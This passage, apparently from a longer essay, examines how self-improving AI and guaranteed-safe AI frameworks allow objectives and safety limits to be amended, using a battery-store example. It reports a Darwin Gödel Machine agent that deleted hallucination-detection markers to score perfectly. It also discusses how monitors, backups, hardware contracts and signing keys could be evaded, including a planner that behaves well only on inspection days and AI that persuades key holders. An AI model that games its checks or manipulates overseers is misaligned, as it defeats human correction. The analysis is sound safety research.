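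They also ran the gate on a real image classifier, allowing two attempts to change its training. The first candidate beat the current model by 11.95 points over 25,000 comparisons, so the gate installed it. The system then trained a second candidate from the newly installed model. This candidate scored 0.43 points better in development, but it won 401 comparisons and lost 405 in the confirmation test, so the gate kept the existing model. Two attempts are little evidence of how the gate would behave over long use.

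The designers specify the objective in advance, and Wu and colleagues state that the framework "cannot repair a misspecified objective". If the battery store's objective ignores the danger to aged cells, more trials will only make the gate more likely to reject a less profitable program that protects those cells.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own Python code. It starts with one agent that has tools for running commands and editing files. An agent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. This produces a new agent, which then attempts the benchmark.

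A new agent enters an archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, so the test for acceptance is looser than the name suggests. An agent's score affects how likely it is to be chosen as a parent. In one run, the agents created at iterations 4 and 56 scored below their parents, but better agents later descended from them. A rule requiring each new agent to outscore its parent would have discarded those two.

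After 80 iterations, the best score on a subset of SWE-bench, which uses problems from real software projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system had learned to edit parts of a file instead of replacing the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in its evolution, so its gains were not limited to one benchmark.

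The agents could change their prompts, tools and workflow, but not the underlying language model, the benchmark, or the rules for keeping agents and choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues point out that the parent-selection process is itself code, so a later version could let agents edit it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, have moved in this direction by making the procedure for modifying agents editable.

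Keeping the benchmark out of the agent's reach did not fully protect it. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve an agent that would stop inventing tool results. The underlying model sometimes wrote a convincing test report without running any tests. To detect this, the researchers put special markers in the record whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool.

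One agent got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions not to change them. This left the detector with nothing to find, although the model could still invent results. Another agent made real progress but scored 1.67, so a gate that relied on the score alone would have selected the first agent. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible. But the agents could still edit code that the evidence passed through, much as a battery planner might control which temperature logs the engineers receive.

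A 2026 successor, *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He), keeps a fixed evaluator but uses 48 programming problems to choose among agents and a different 100 to report their performance. With GPT-4o, the score on the second set rose from 81.2% for the starting agent to 87.0%. Using separate problems can reveal that an agent has merely adapted to the first 48, but not that the benchmark defines a correct answer wrongly, because both sets use the same definition.

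### Agents that revise their evaluators

Some systems built in 2026 do change the evaluator. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) lets AI reviewers evolve alongside the agents whose work they judge. During each period of the search, called an epoch, one reviewer grades all the agents while candidate replacements take a test on examples with known answers. At the end of the epoch, a candidate replaces the reviewer only if it has a higher estimated score on that test. The system then erases the old reviewer's grades, since grades from two reviewers would not be comparable.

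On DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, the resulting coder passed 82.1% of unseen tasks, compared with 75.0% for a similar search with a fixed evaluator. Here the reviewer supplemented the benchmark's own tests. The approach can also be used where no automatic test exists, such as in writing scientific papers. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of papers from the best evolved writer and 21.8% from the fixed-evaluator writer. No human reviewers saw the papers, so the higher acceptance rate does not necessarily mean the papers were better.

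The test for new reviewers is a fixed dataset that Iacob and colleagues call the ground-truth anchor. For paper reviewing it consists of past decisions to accept or reject papers, and for mathematical proofs it consists of grades given by people. Let Q(e) be the true score of reviewer e on the anchor. If every estimated score is within η of the true one, then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

A new reviewer can therefore be at most slightly worse than the old one by the anchor's standard. The theorem doesn't cover errors in the anchor.

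In one experiment, the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. To counter this kind of leniency, Iacob and colleagues added a second objective to their own search, which rewarded reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that a since-replaced reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted human and AI papers at similar rates, but was less accurate on the anchor than the lenient reviewer. Judged only by the anchor, the correction would have looked like a step backwards, as the corrected utility function did in the Gödel machine's case. Unlike in that case, people could change the criterion from outside. Their new criterion also reflected their own judgement, since it rewarded rejecting those papers regardless of merit.

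Other systems also depend on outside standards. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes a checking program that evolves with the agent, but a new version replaces the old one only if it meets set criteria when both are tested on the same comparisons. *VeriEvolve* (2026) reviews several such designs and finds that each still checks an improved evaluator against an external benchmark, a formal verifier, known answers or human judgement. Its own method creates evaluators without the benchmark's verifier, then uses that verifier to decide which to admit.

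*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect some of this dependence. It studies an agent that learns a rule by asking a teacher questions. The agent may rewrite the program that chooses its questions, but a protected check determines when it has learned enough to do without the teacher. The check relies on a specification of which answers would show that the agent has learned enough. Lu proves that no general procedure can produce this specification for every family of programs, although it is easy to supply for many particular families. In those cases the agent can safely revise how it learns, but someone else remains responsible for the specification.

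## The guaranteed-safe AI framework of 2024

Dalrymple and colleagues build this dependence on an outside standard into guaranteed-safe AI. Their framework checks the AI against the standard but leaves the standard itself to people, who then need some way to find out when it is wrong.

### The definition

A guaranteed-safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which a world model, a specification and a verifier produce together. Dalrymple and colleagues set three criteria:

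1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This can be a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on the right answer with more computing time.
3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it errs on the side of caution.

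An appendix restates the definition in symbols. A policy π chooses actions on the basis of past observations and actions. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification ψ gives each pair of policy and model a score ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, which the verifier V_ψ computes or estimates. A guaranteed-safe AI system is then

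⟨π, m, ψ, V_ψ⟩, where V_ψ(π, m) lies in some permissible set.

For the battery store, ψ might be the probability that every cell stays at or below 60 °C for the next week, and the permissible set might contain only scores of at least 0.999.

The definition has no step for changing m or ψ, but it doesn't forbid changes. If an engineer replaces 60 with 50, the result is a different ψ and therefore a different system, which needs its own guarantee. The definition doesn't specify who may make that replacement or what evidence they need.

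### Which levels leave room for revision

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety they would bring if they worked. World models range from level 0 to level 5, specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10. The verifier scale runs from no guarantee to proofs short enough for people to read. It matters least here because even the best verifier would enforce a wrong limit in the specification.

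A level 1 world model is a black-box simulator trained on data. Engineers might notice that it gets aged cells wrong but not know which part to fix. A level 3 model describes causes and their probable effects, and human experts have fully audited it, so they can find the equation for heating and add a term for age.

Level 3 also allows a distribution over several models, which can help before anyone has found the mistake. Suppose the limit is 50 °C and the engineers assign 80% weight to a model in which all cells behave alike and 20% to one in which aged cells run 8 °C hotter. A plan that peaks at 49 °C under the first model peaks at 57 °C under the second. It has a 20% probability of breaking the limit, so a gate that allows at most a 1% risk will block it. Thermometer readings can later shift the weights, and some researchers want AI to learn the whole distribution from data. But if the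 distribution includes no model in which aged cells run hotter, the gate will accept the plan.

At level 4, a formal proof shows that the model is a sound simplification of physical laws. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes such models as still challenging to construct. Level 5 uses no world model and requires a proof that holds in every possible world. This eliminates world-model errors but makes most useful proofs about batteries impossible, since the cells ignite at 20 °C in some possible world.

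The 60 °C limit is a level 3 specification, a hand-written rule about something fairly easy to express. At level 4, a specification can use neural networks to connect human concepts with physical states. If a network has learned the wrong idea of "damaged cell", an engineer can't correct it by editing a line of text. Level 5 specifications consist of parts that AI writes and people audit, so an engineer can replace the clause about temperature without rewriting the one about fire doors.

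Level 7 is a specification that completely encodes everything humans might want, in all contexts. Such a specification would never need an amendment. The danger is that people could mistakenly believe a specification had reached level 7, and would then see little reason to keep a way of changing it. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, explains that specifications will often state which conditions a system may or may not enter in a particular setting, without trying to capture human preferences as a whole.

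### Who can change the limit

In the guaranteed-safe framework, the specification ψ is a constraint outside the AI, so an engineer can lower the battery store's temperature limit by editing ψ. The Gödel machine rejected the same correction because the correction scored lower under the old utility function. In the guaranteed-safe framework, nobody has to prove that the store will earn more, because ψ doesn't include revenue. At the next check, the verifier will reject any plan that takes aged cells to 58 °C.

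The framework therefore doesn't have the Gödel machine's kind of lock-in, but only the people who control the limit can correct it. If they never learn that aged cells are unsafe above 50 °C, the gate will enforce 60 °C indefinitely. If a regulator owns the limit and meets twice a year, an error found just after a meeting can remain uncorrected for six months. Collective deliberation may make a limit more legitimate, but it will probably also make it slower to change.

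Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to generate many world models and suggest specifications. Human control then depends on whether people understand the models and specifications they approve, which is doubtful if the definitions run to thousands of lines.

AI can also help people find mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to generate cases that one candidate specification allows and another forbids. If the two specifications set limits of 50 °C and 60 °C, such a case would be a plan that takes an aged cell to 55 °C. An engineer who had never thought about ageing would now have to decide whether that was acceptable. The engineer might still decide wrongly, and the case would never come up unless someone had proposed a lower limit. Ammann adds that specifications need version control and tools for collaborative editing so people can keep improving them.

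The framework makes no assumptions about how the AI was produced, so the planner could still be a revenue maximiser with a reason to oppose a lower limit. A specification about temperature does not stop such a planner from influencing the engineers. The planner could charge aged cells gently on inspection days and hard on other days, and every plan would pass.

Ammann answers a related worry, that a very capable AI might hide messages or harmful effects in the details of an approved solution. The verifier could demand a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI could then either give that answer or decline, which limits its influence to one bit of information. A weaker version would cap how much freedom the AI has in choosing among solutions. This would remove most of the planner's opportunities, since it couldn't pick plans to suit the inspectors. But even one bit can matter,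 because if the planner declined whenever the engineers tried a limit of 50 °C, they might conclude that the limit was unworkable.

### Margins and monitoring

The world model can allow for its own errors in advance. As Ammann explains, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 can be accurate without being exact. Suppose the engineers allow for cells running up to w degrees hotter than predicted. The gate then accepts a plan only if m(p) + w ≤ L. If the model understates the temperature by b degrees, the hottest real temperature that can pass is

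L + b − w.

If the correct limit is 50 °C and the model understates the temperature of the store's aged cells by 8 °C, a margin of 10 °C keeps those cells at or below 48 °C, but a margin of 5 °C lets them reach 53 °C. The engineers therefore have to choose a margin at least as large as an error they haven't measured. The margin also restricts new cells more than necessary, because the model already predicts their temperatures correctly.

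Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring the running system for signs that the world model is inaccurate. Robotics researchers already had a method for this. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) describes ModelPlex, which derives monitors from a verified model by automatic proof. At each step, the monitor checks whether the change from the previous sensor readings to the new ones is consistent with the model. If it isn't, the robot stops. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), these monitors check compliance with the whole model as well as the safety of the controller's decisions.

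According to *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), a monitor can discard a wrong control decision before it reaches the machinery, but it can detect a wrong model only through its physical effects. The store's monitor could block a forbidden charging command before any current flowed, but it could detect that aged cells run hot only by letting some of them heat up.

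Like the thermometer, the monitor responds to errors in the model but not to errors in the limit:

| Limit for aged cells | Predicted peak | Measured peak | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 °C (correct) | 49 °C | 57 °C | Alarm |
| 60 °C (too high) | 58 °C | 58 °C | None |
| 60 °C (too high) | 58 °C | 66 °C | Alarm |

In the last case, the engineers respond to the alarm by correcting the model. The alarms then stop, but the gate still accepts plans that take aged cells to 60 °C.

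Correcting the model can even make the store more dangerous. Suppose the model *overstates* the temperature of aged cells by 10 °C. With the wrong limit of 60 °C, their real temperature can't exceed 50 °C, so they are safe by accident. Once the monitor detects the mismatch and the engineers correct the model, aged cells can reach 60 °C. An alarm about the model should therefore also prompt a review of the limit.

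The monitor could detect that the limit was wrong only if someone had thought to install sensors for damage, such as swelling or lost capacity, and to include predictions of damage at each temperature in the model.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents refine verifiable world models as they act, which might let the store repair its temperature model without waiting for an engineer. Agents would also detect and correct deviations from intended specifications, but a plan that peaks at 58 °C complies with a written limit of 60 °C.

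The guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and run-time monitoring tests whether it is. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called such monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless" if there really were a guarantee. That is a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed", but it isn't a good argument against the design.

### Backup systems and finite deployment

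When the monitor raises an alarm, the operator could disable the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this isn't always safe, for example when the AI is driving a car. They therefore want a trustworthy backup system that can bring the main system to a safe state. In their car example, the backup has a more restricted specification and relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. The battery store's backup might cut the charging current and run the cooling fans.

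Engineers call this general arrangement a Simplex architecture. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still uses it, pairing a high-performance learning controller with a monitor and a verified safe controller. But some tasks have no obvious equivalent of cutting the current. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) studies agents that handle long-lived engineering designs, simulations and product records, and notes that there may be no single safe controller for them.

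A backup can also make the main controller easier to verify. Ammann describes a version called black-box Simplex, which requires proof over a horizon as short as two steps that the backup could still recover, rather than proof that the main controller will always be safe. If each step is a minute and two more minutes of charging would put the store beyond recovery, the backup takes over at the next step.

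This proof still depends on the temperature model and the limit. If the model understates how quickly aged cells heat up, the backup may take over too late. If both controllers use the 60 °C limit, the backup will treat 58 °C as safe and won't cool the cells. A separate backup protects against a specification error only if its specification doesn't contain the same error.

Finite deployment is a further precaution. The operator can approve the AI for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Dalrymple and colleagues note that shorter periods also make verification easier, because the proof has to cover less time.

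The main advantage for amendments is that the system stops by default. If approval lasts a week, a new temperature limit can take effect within a week of its adoption without anyone interrupting the running system. The engineers only need to control the next approval, so they don't need the planner's cooperation.

But the new verification will give the same answer if nobody changes the premises. A plan that passed last week against a limit of 60 °C will pass again this week. Expiry would help against specification errors only if the operator required people to review the limit at each renewal, with fresh evidence about the cells.

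### How a small chance of error adds up

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the strength of a guarantee should reflect the reliability of the world model, and they give a simple example. Suppose a specification covers n steps, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. If the verifier proves that a policy satisfies the specification relative to the model, the policy should satisfy it in the real world with a probability of at least

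(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε, at both of the first two steps with probability at least (1 − ε)², and at all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If it is right at all n steps, the proof applies to the real world. The policy may still be safe if the model is wrong at some step, so the formula gives a minimum probability of safety.

Let ε be 0.001, and let each step be an hour of charging:

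| Steps | Time | Minimum probability that the specification holds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 hours | 0.990 |
| 100 | About four days | 0.905 |
| 1,000 | About six weeks | 0.368 |

The last figure means that, with this proof and this estimate of the model's reliability, the engineers can't guarantee more than a 36.8% chance that the store won't overheat. The actual chance of overheating could be lower than 63%. To guarantee 99% over 1,000 steps, the engineers would need to reduce ε to about 0.00001.

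Splitting the run into shorter deployments doesn't raise the overall minimum probability. Ten periods of 100 steps, each with a minimum probability of 0.905, give 0.905¹⁰, or about 0.368 again. Renewal helps if the engineers use what they learned to lower ε, or if the monitor and backup intervene before a model error does harm.

For the formula to hold, ε must also cap the chance of error at each step given that the model has made no earlier errors. If ε caps only the overall chance of error at each step, each error could occur in a different run. The minimum chance of a run without errors is then 1 − nε, which for ε = 0.001 is 0.9 after 100 steps and zero after 1,000.

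The engineers also have to estimate ε. If they arrive at 0.001 by testing new cells, the estimate is of little use for a store full of aged ones, where the model may be wrong on every hot day. And the formula leaves out specification errors. If ε = 0 and the limit is 60 °C, the store's aged cells are guaranteed to stay at or below 60 °C, but that temperature can damage them.

### Pressures to leave the specification alone

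Nothing in the framework prevents people from amending a specification, but parts of it could make them reluctant to do so or keep them from seeing the need.

The third criterion requires a model of all future effects that are *relevant to the specification*, so what the model covers depends on what the specification mentions. If the store's specification concerns only temperature, the world model can leave out toxic gas from damaged cells. The monitor then has no prediction about gas to compare with reality, so omitting gas from the specification can also remove one way of discovering the omission.

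Adding gas later would take a lot of effort, because the engineers would have to model the chemistry, the ventilation and how people move around the building, and then verify the system again. After years of work on a complete temperature model, they might be tempted to declare gas out of scope.

Long guarantees create a further difficulty because the specification may be amended while they are in force. Suppose the store holds a five-year certificate for the 60 °C limit. If the regulator lowers the limit in year three, the certificate no longer shows that the store meets the rules, so the owner has a reason to oppose the change. The owner would lose much less if certificates lasted only a week.

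Critics doubt that anyone can meet the third criterion in complex settings. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Dickson adds that even with such rules, software would struggle to get accurate enough data about initial conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that one kind of proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

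Ammann replies that a cautious model can leave out most of the detail. To guarantee that a virus won't infect people, for example, researchers wouldn't have to simulate a whole body. They could check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. It gives up precision for safety, but it still assumes that the researchers have a complete list of the surface proteins and can model each interaction reliably. If the list turns out to be incomplete, somebody has to be able to amend it.

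Dalrymple and colleagues observe that developers have to pay for thorough safety tests again with each new AI system, which tempts them to test less thoroughly. They hope that a good specification will make each later system much cheaper to verify. Reusing a specification could make safety much more affordable, but it would also copy any mistake in the specification into every system that used it.

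Suppose 200 battery stores each need a temperature limit, and any team that writes one has a 5% chance of getting it dangerously wrong. If a different team writes the limit for each store and their errors are independent, about 10 stores will have a bad limit. If one team writes a single limit for all 200, the expected number is still 10, but there is a 5% chance that every store has a bad limit, and otherwise none do. Comparing limits between stores would no longer expose the mistake, because they would all be the same.

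When 200 stores share a specification, a cell failure at any of them can reveal an error to all, and one amendment can correct it everywhere. But all 200 systems must then be verified again, so reuse saves the most when the specification stays the same. Every store may also lose revenue, and the owners may fight the amendment harder than a single owner would.

### Making assumptions explicit

In response to the objection that the world is too complex to model, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that any method for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the real world that could be wrong. Testing, for example, assumes that the test situations resemble those in which people will use the system. A world model at least makes such assumptions explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them, as they can in other safety-critical industries.

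"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also argues that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This seems right, but it doesn't follow that people could obtain such a model in a form they can audit, or before the dangerous AI exists.

The reply about explicit assumptions is stronger for some uses than for others. Ammann thinks the framework suits areas with solid science and little chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She doesn't recommend it for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. The battery store is clearly a suitable use. Its 60 °C limit is a number in a file, which a battery chemist can read and object to.

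The faulty temperature model is harder to challenge in this way. It has no variable for a cell's age, which implies that age makes no difference, but this assumption does not appear in any of its equations. A regulator could check every line and still not think to ask about aged cells.

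## Safety contracts enforced by hardware

If an engineer can change a temperature limit by editing a file, so can an AI with access to the file. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose moving such limits into hardware that physically cannot break them. Dalrymple and colleagues later included the proposal in their wider framework. The hardware protects the limit from the AI but also makes it harder for engineers to correct.

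### Provable contracts

A *provably compliant system* is anything, from a chip to an institution, that provably meets a formal specification. Compliant software is *proof-carrying code*, which can produce on demand a proof that running it will satisfy the specification. In a 1998 thesis, George Necula proposed the idea for modest guarantees such as type safety, which prevents a program from treating text as a number. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to find proofs of much more demanding properties. Their examples of compliant hardware include a lock that opens only for the right key and a graphics processor that will not run code without a proof.

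A *provable contract* is secure hardware that checks that a formal specification is met before it allows an action. In the battery store, it might be the action gate for the 60 °C limit, sealed in a box between the AI planner and the switches that control the current.

A provable contract should be impossible to break, unlike an ordinary contract, which a company can break at the risk of ending up in court. In the conference talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) defined "provable" to mean that the laws of physics rule out the harm.

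Under the proposal, AI may write the code and the proof but not the proof checker. People write the specification, with AI helping to make it complete. Every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to build devices that run code only if it comes with a proof that it meets standards agreed by society. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to drug approval, except that enforcement would be automatic. Officials can stop enforcing a drug rule the same day they find it harmful, but a chip will go on enforcing a harmful rule unless its designers included a way to change it.

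### Erased keys and expiring permissions

A sealed box gives little protection if an attacker can open it and rewire the switches. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors that detect changes in temperature, pressure, acceleration and electromagnetic radiation. When the sensors detect an intrusion, the device erases its cryptographic keys, the secret numbers that it uses to authorise actions. Engineers call this *zeroisation*. An attacker who opens the store's box then has no keys to authorise commands to the switches.

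Zeroisation also lets an attacker who can't take control of the store shut it down by drilling into the box. The sensors can't distinguish a thief from an engineer who has come to replace 60 with 50.

The paper also describes permissions that expire. "Mortal AI" has an expiry date, after which compliant hardware with its own secure clock will not run it. "Throttled AI" needs a steady supply of digital tokens, an idea that Tegmark and Omohundro credit to Anthony Aguirre. A regulator might issue tokens to an approved project, which would share them among its machines. If the tokens expire quickly, the regulator can shut down every system that depends on them by issuing no more.

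The system stops by default, as with finite deployment in the 2024 framework, so an AI can't keep running by cutting its connection to the regulator. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses a similar scheme called offline licensing. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* explains that chips under this scheme need cryptographic authorisation from a regulator.

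### Contracts about contracts

To let people change a contract, Tegmark and Omohundro propose *provable meta-contracts*, secure hardware that controls how people create and update other contracts. A meta-contract might define a voting procedure, or require every contract to obey local laws. At the highest level, one might encode basic human values that all contracts must satisfy. The paper doesn't specify who would vote, and it leaves several other parts of the system without an amendment procedure:

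| Part of the system | Who could change it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's code | The AI or its developers | By proving that the new code complies |
| An expiring permission | Its issuer, such as a regulator | By issuing a different one, or none |
| A contract, such as the 60 °C limit | Unspecified voters | By the procedure in a meta-contract |
| A meta-contract | Not specified | Possibly under a higher meta-contract |
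| Basic values at the highest level | Not specified | No procedure given |
| The proof checker | People, but not the AI | No procedure given |

Unless designers add a procedure, the highest-level values and the proof checker are beyond amendment, and correcting either would mean replacing the hardware.

A meta-contract can restrict how people make an amendment or what the amendment may contain. Suppose the store's meta-contract requires only that four of seven regulators vote for a change. Any four can then lower the limit to 50 °C without proving anything about the result. Now suppose a higher meta-contract requires the store to guarantee a hospital 100 megawatt-hours a day, but the store can deliver only 80 under the 50 °C limit. Nobody can prove that the amended contract complies, so the hardware rejects it even if all seven regulators vote for it. The Gödel machine rejected its correction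 for much the same reason, because the change had to pass a test based on the old goal.

Restrictions on content protect against corrupt regulators. With voting alone, four bribed regulators could raise the limit to 90 °C. A fixed ceiling of 60 °C would prevent that and still let honest regulators lower the limit. It would also block a higher limit for some future type of cell that was safe at 80 °C, but that mistake would cost money without endangering anyone. Ceilings are therefore safer to fix permanently than guarantees of service. A formal statement of basic human values would probably contain both ceilings and guarantees.

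### Amendment keys and their misuse

Tamper-resistant hardware treats any unauthorised change as an attack, so anyone who wants to amend it needs a credential it will accept, such as a *digital signature*. The regulator signs the new limit with a secret key, and the device checks the signature with the matching public key. Anyone who steals the secret key can sign a limit of 90 °C, and the device will accept it.

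Tegmark and Omohundro warn that AI may persuade, bribe or blackmail people, which makes small, powerful groups targets. They propose provable contracts partly to avoid relying on such groups, but whoever can amend the contracts becomes a target instead. People entrusted with keys can also be careless. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a report that the code guarding against unauthorised launches of US nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years.

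Requiring several signatures reduces the danger. Suppose there are n keys, a change needs k signatures, and thieves have an independent chance p of copying each key. The probability that they can make an amendment is

P = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i keys from n. Holders may also lose their keys, and the more signatures a change needs, the fewer losses it takes to block a repair. If the chances of theft and loss are both 5% per key, the results are:

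| Signatures needed | Thieves can amend | Holders cannot amend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

Requiring three of five keys is much better on both counts than relying on a single key. But if all five holders use the same brand of security device, one flaw may expose every key. A revenue-maximising planner also wouldn't need to steal keys if it could persuade three honest holders that 70 °C was safe.

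The hardware could require fewer signatures for cautious changes. For example, it could require one signature to lower the temperature limit and three to raise it. A thief with one key could then stop the store by setting the limit to 5 °C, but couldn't overheat it.

### The 60 °C limit in a chip, in firmware and in a permission

If the 60 °C limit is part of a chip's circuitry, the only way to change it is to replace the chip. If the store has 500 controllers and technicians can replace 20 a day, the last one will enforce the old limit for 25 days after the work starts, and manufacturing the new chips may take months. Meanwhile, the engineers can add a second gate in ordinary software that rejects any plan above 50 °C. A plan then has to pass both gates, so the effective limit is

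min(60 °C, 50 °C) = 50 °C.

This stopgap can only make the rules stricter. If the chip enforced a limit of 42 °C, a second gate in software could not raise it to 60 °C. The software gate also lacks the chip's physical protection, so the planner might find a way around it.

*Firmware* is software stored inside a device. If the limit is in signed firmware, the regulator can sign a new version and all 500 controllers can install it within minutes. The controllers must also reject earlier versions, because otherwise an attacker could reinstall the one with the 60 °C limit, which still has a valid signature.

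The third option is a permission that states the limit and expires every week. The regulator writes 50 °C into the next permission, and even a controller that has lost its connection will stop charging when its old one expires. The expiry should stop only charging, since hot cells still need their cooling fans.

Shorter permissions bring faster repairs but also more interruptions. If each renewal independently has a 0.1% chance of failing, weekly renewal gives a 5% chance of at least one stoppage in a year:

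1 − 0.999⁵² ≈ 0.05.

Daily renewal raises that to 31%. Whoever controls the renewals, including someone who steals the regulator's key, can shut down every store that depends on them.

### Dickson's criticism and the replies

All these repairs assume hardware that behaves as its proof describes. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that people can model and measure the physical world well enough for such proofs, and points out that a proof covers symbols, not the machine. Engineers used formal verification on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. The proof covered the computer's logic but could not rule out a failed landing, or even a defective transistor. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

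Dickson also asks how anyone could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. The buyer of a DNA synthesiser might check a proof that the design can't produce a dangerous pathogen, but still not know whether the wiring matches the design. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would need intensive, continuous physical inspection. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that cryptographic authentication can tie a proof to a particular system, but accepts that people would also need to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

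Tampering can be very hard to detect. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack in which a hidden capacitor, charged by a rare instruction, eventually opens a back door in a chip. They propose protected manufacturing and designs that are easier to inspect. But opening a sealed device to inspect it may trigger zeroisation, which erases its keys.

In an online discussion of Dickson's article, Omohundro defended a narrower goal. A DNA synthesiser could refuse any sequence without a signature from a governing body, so it wouldn't need to predict which sequences are harmful. The proof would then cover only the mechanism that checks signatures, which is far easier to model than a human body. Experts would still have to decide what to sign, but they could change their minds without replacing the machine.

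Omohundro also pointed out that engineers build reliable bridges from precise design rules, and that software could prove that a design follows them. Another commenter objected that those rules work for people who want the bridge to stand, and that a saboteur could follow every rule and still build one that collapsed. Omohundro agreed that current practice probably wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries, and proposed proofs that cover every action available to a specified class of attackers.

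That answer is only as good as the description of the attackers. Omohundro gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack in which a program repeatedly accesses some memory cells until bits in neighbouring cells flip. A proof about the chip's digital logic would not cover this attack, because it exploits the chip's physics. If a sealed controller has this weakness, even the gate that protects its limit may be unreliable. Omohundro wants systems designed so that people can update them with new knowledge, so even the best-protected hardware needs to be amendable.

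Martinez Suñe, another commenter, replied that guaranteed-safe AI is meant to limit the probability of failure, not eliminate it. This is true of the 2024 framework, but Dickson could fairly point to the 2023 paper's stronger claim that proof is the only guaranteed way to control AI.

Tegmark and Omohundro base part of that claim on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. They argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. This argument works for a computer that the axioms describe completely, but for a battery store, a missing proof may only mean that the axioms leave something out. If they omit the age of the cells, nobody can prove that a plan that runs the cells hot is safe, even if every cell is new.

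### Locks and prototype chips

*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) proposed a small physical test, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. In the comments, Zac Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody would produce one by the end of 2026. The bet requires a verified design, at least a thousand possible keys and three physical copies, which must then withstand expert attempts to pick them by the end of 2027. The person who took the bet later put the chance of meeting the first deadline below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months.

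A larger effort, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), concerns AI chips. It combines a tamper-proof enclosure with a processor that, according to IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, can verify claims and optionally enforce them. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) predicted compelling prototypes by the end of 2025, given a concerted research effort. Developers demonstrated an early prototype in November 2024, but the technical report *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) still listed the secure enclosure, the processor and the automated checking of guarantees as future projects. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (April 2026) included tamper-proof enclosures among proposed solutions.

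FlexHEG designers plan for amendments, and *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* explains that authorised parties can change the rules through firmware updates. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) envisages rules set by mutual agreement, on open-source hardware that resists tampering even by states. A companion report on international agreements, also titled *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), considers the balance of power and national sovereignty. If two rival states must both sign every update, either can block the repair of a faulty rule, but if one can sign alone, the other has little reason to trust the chips.

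## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

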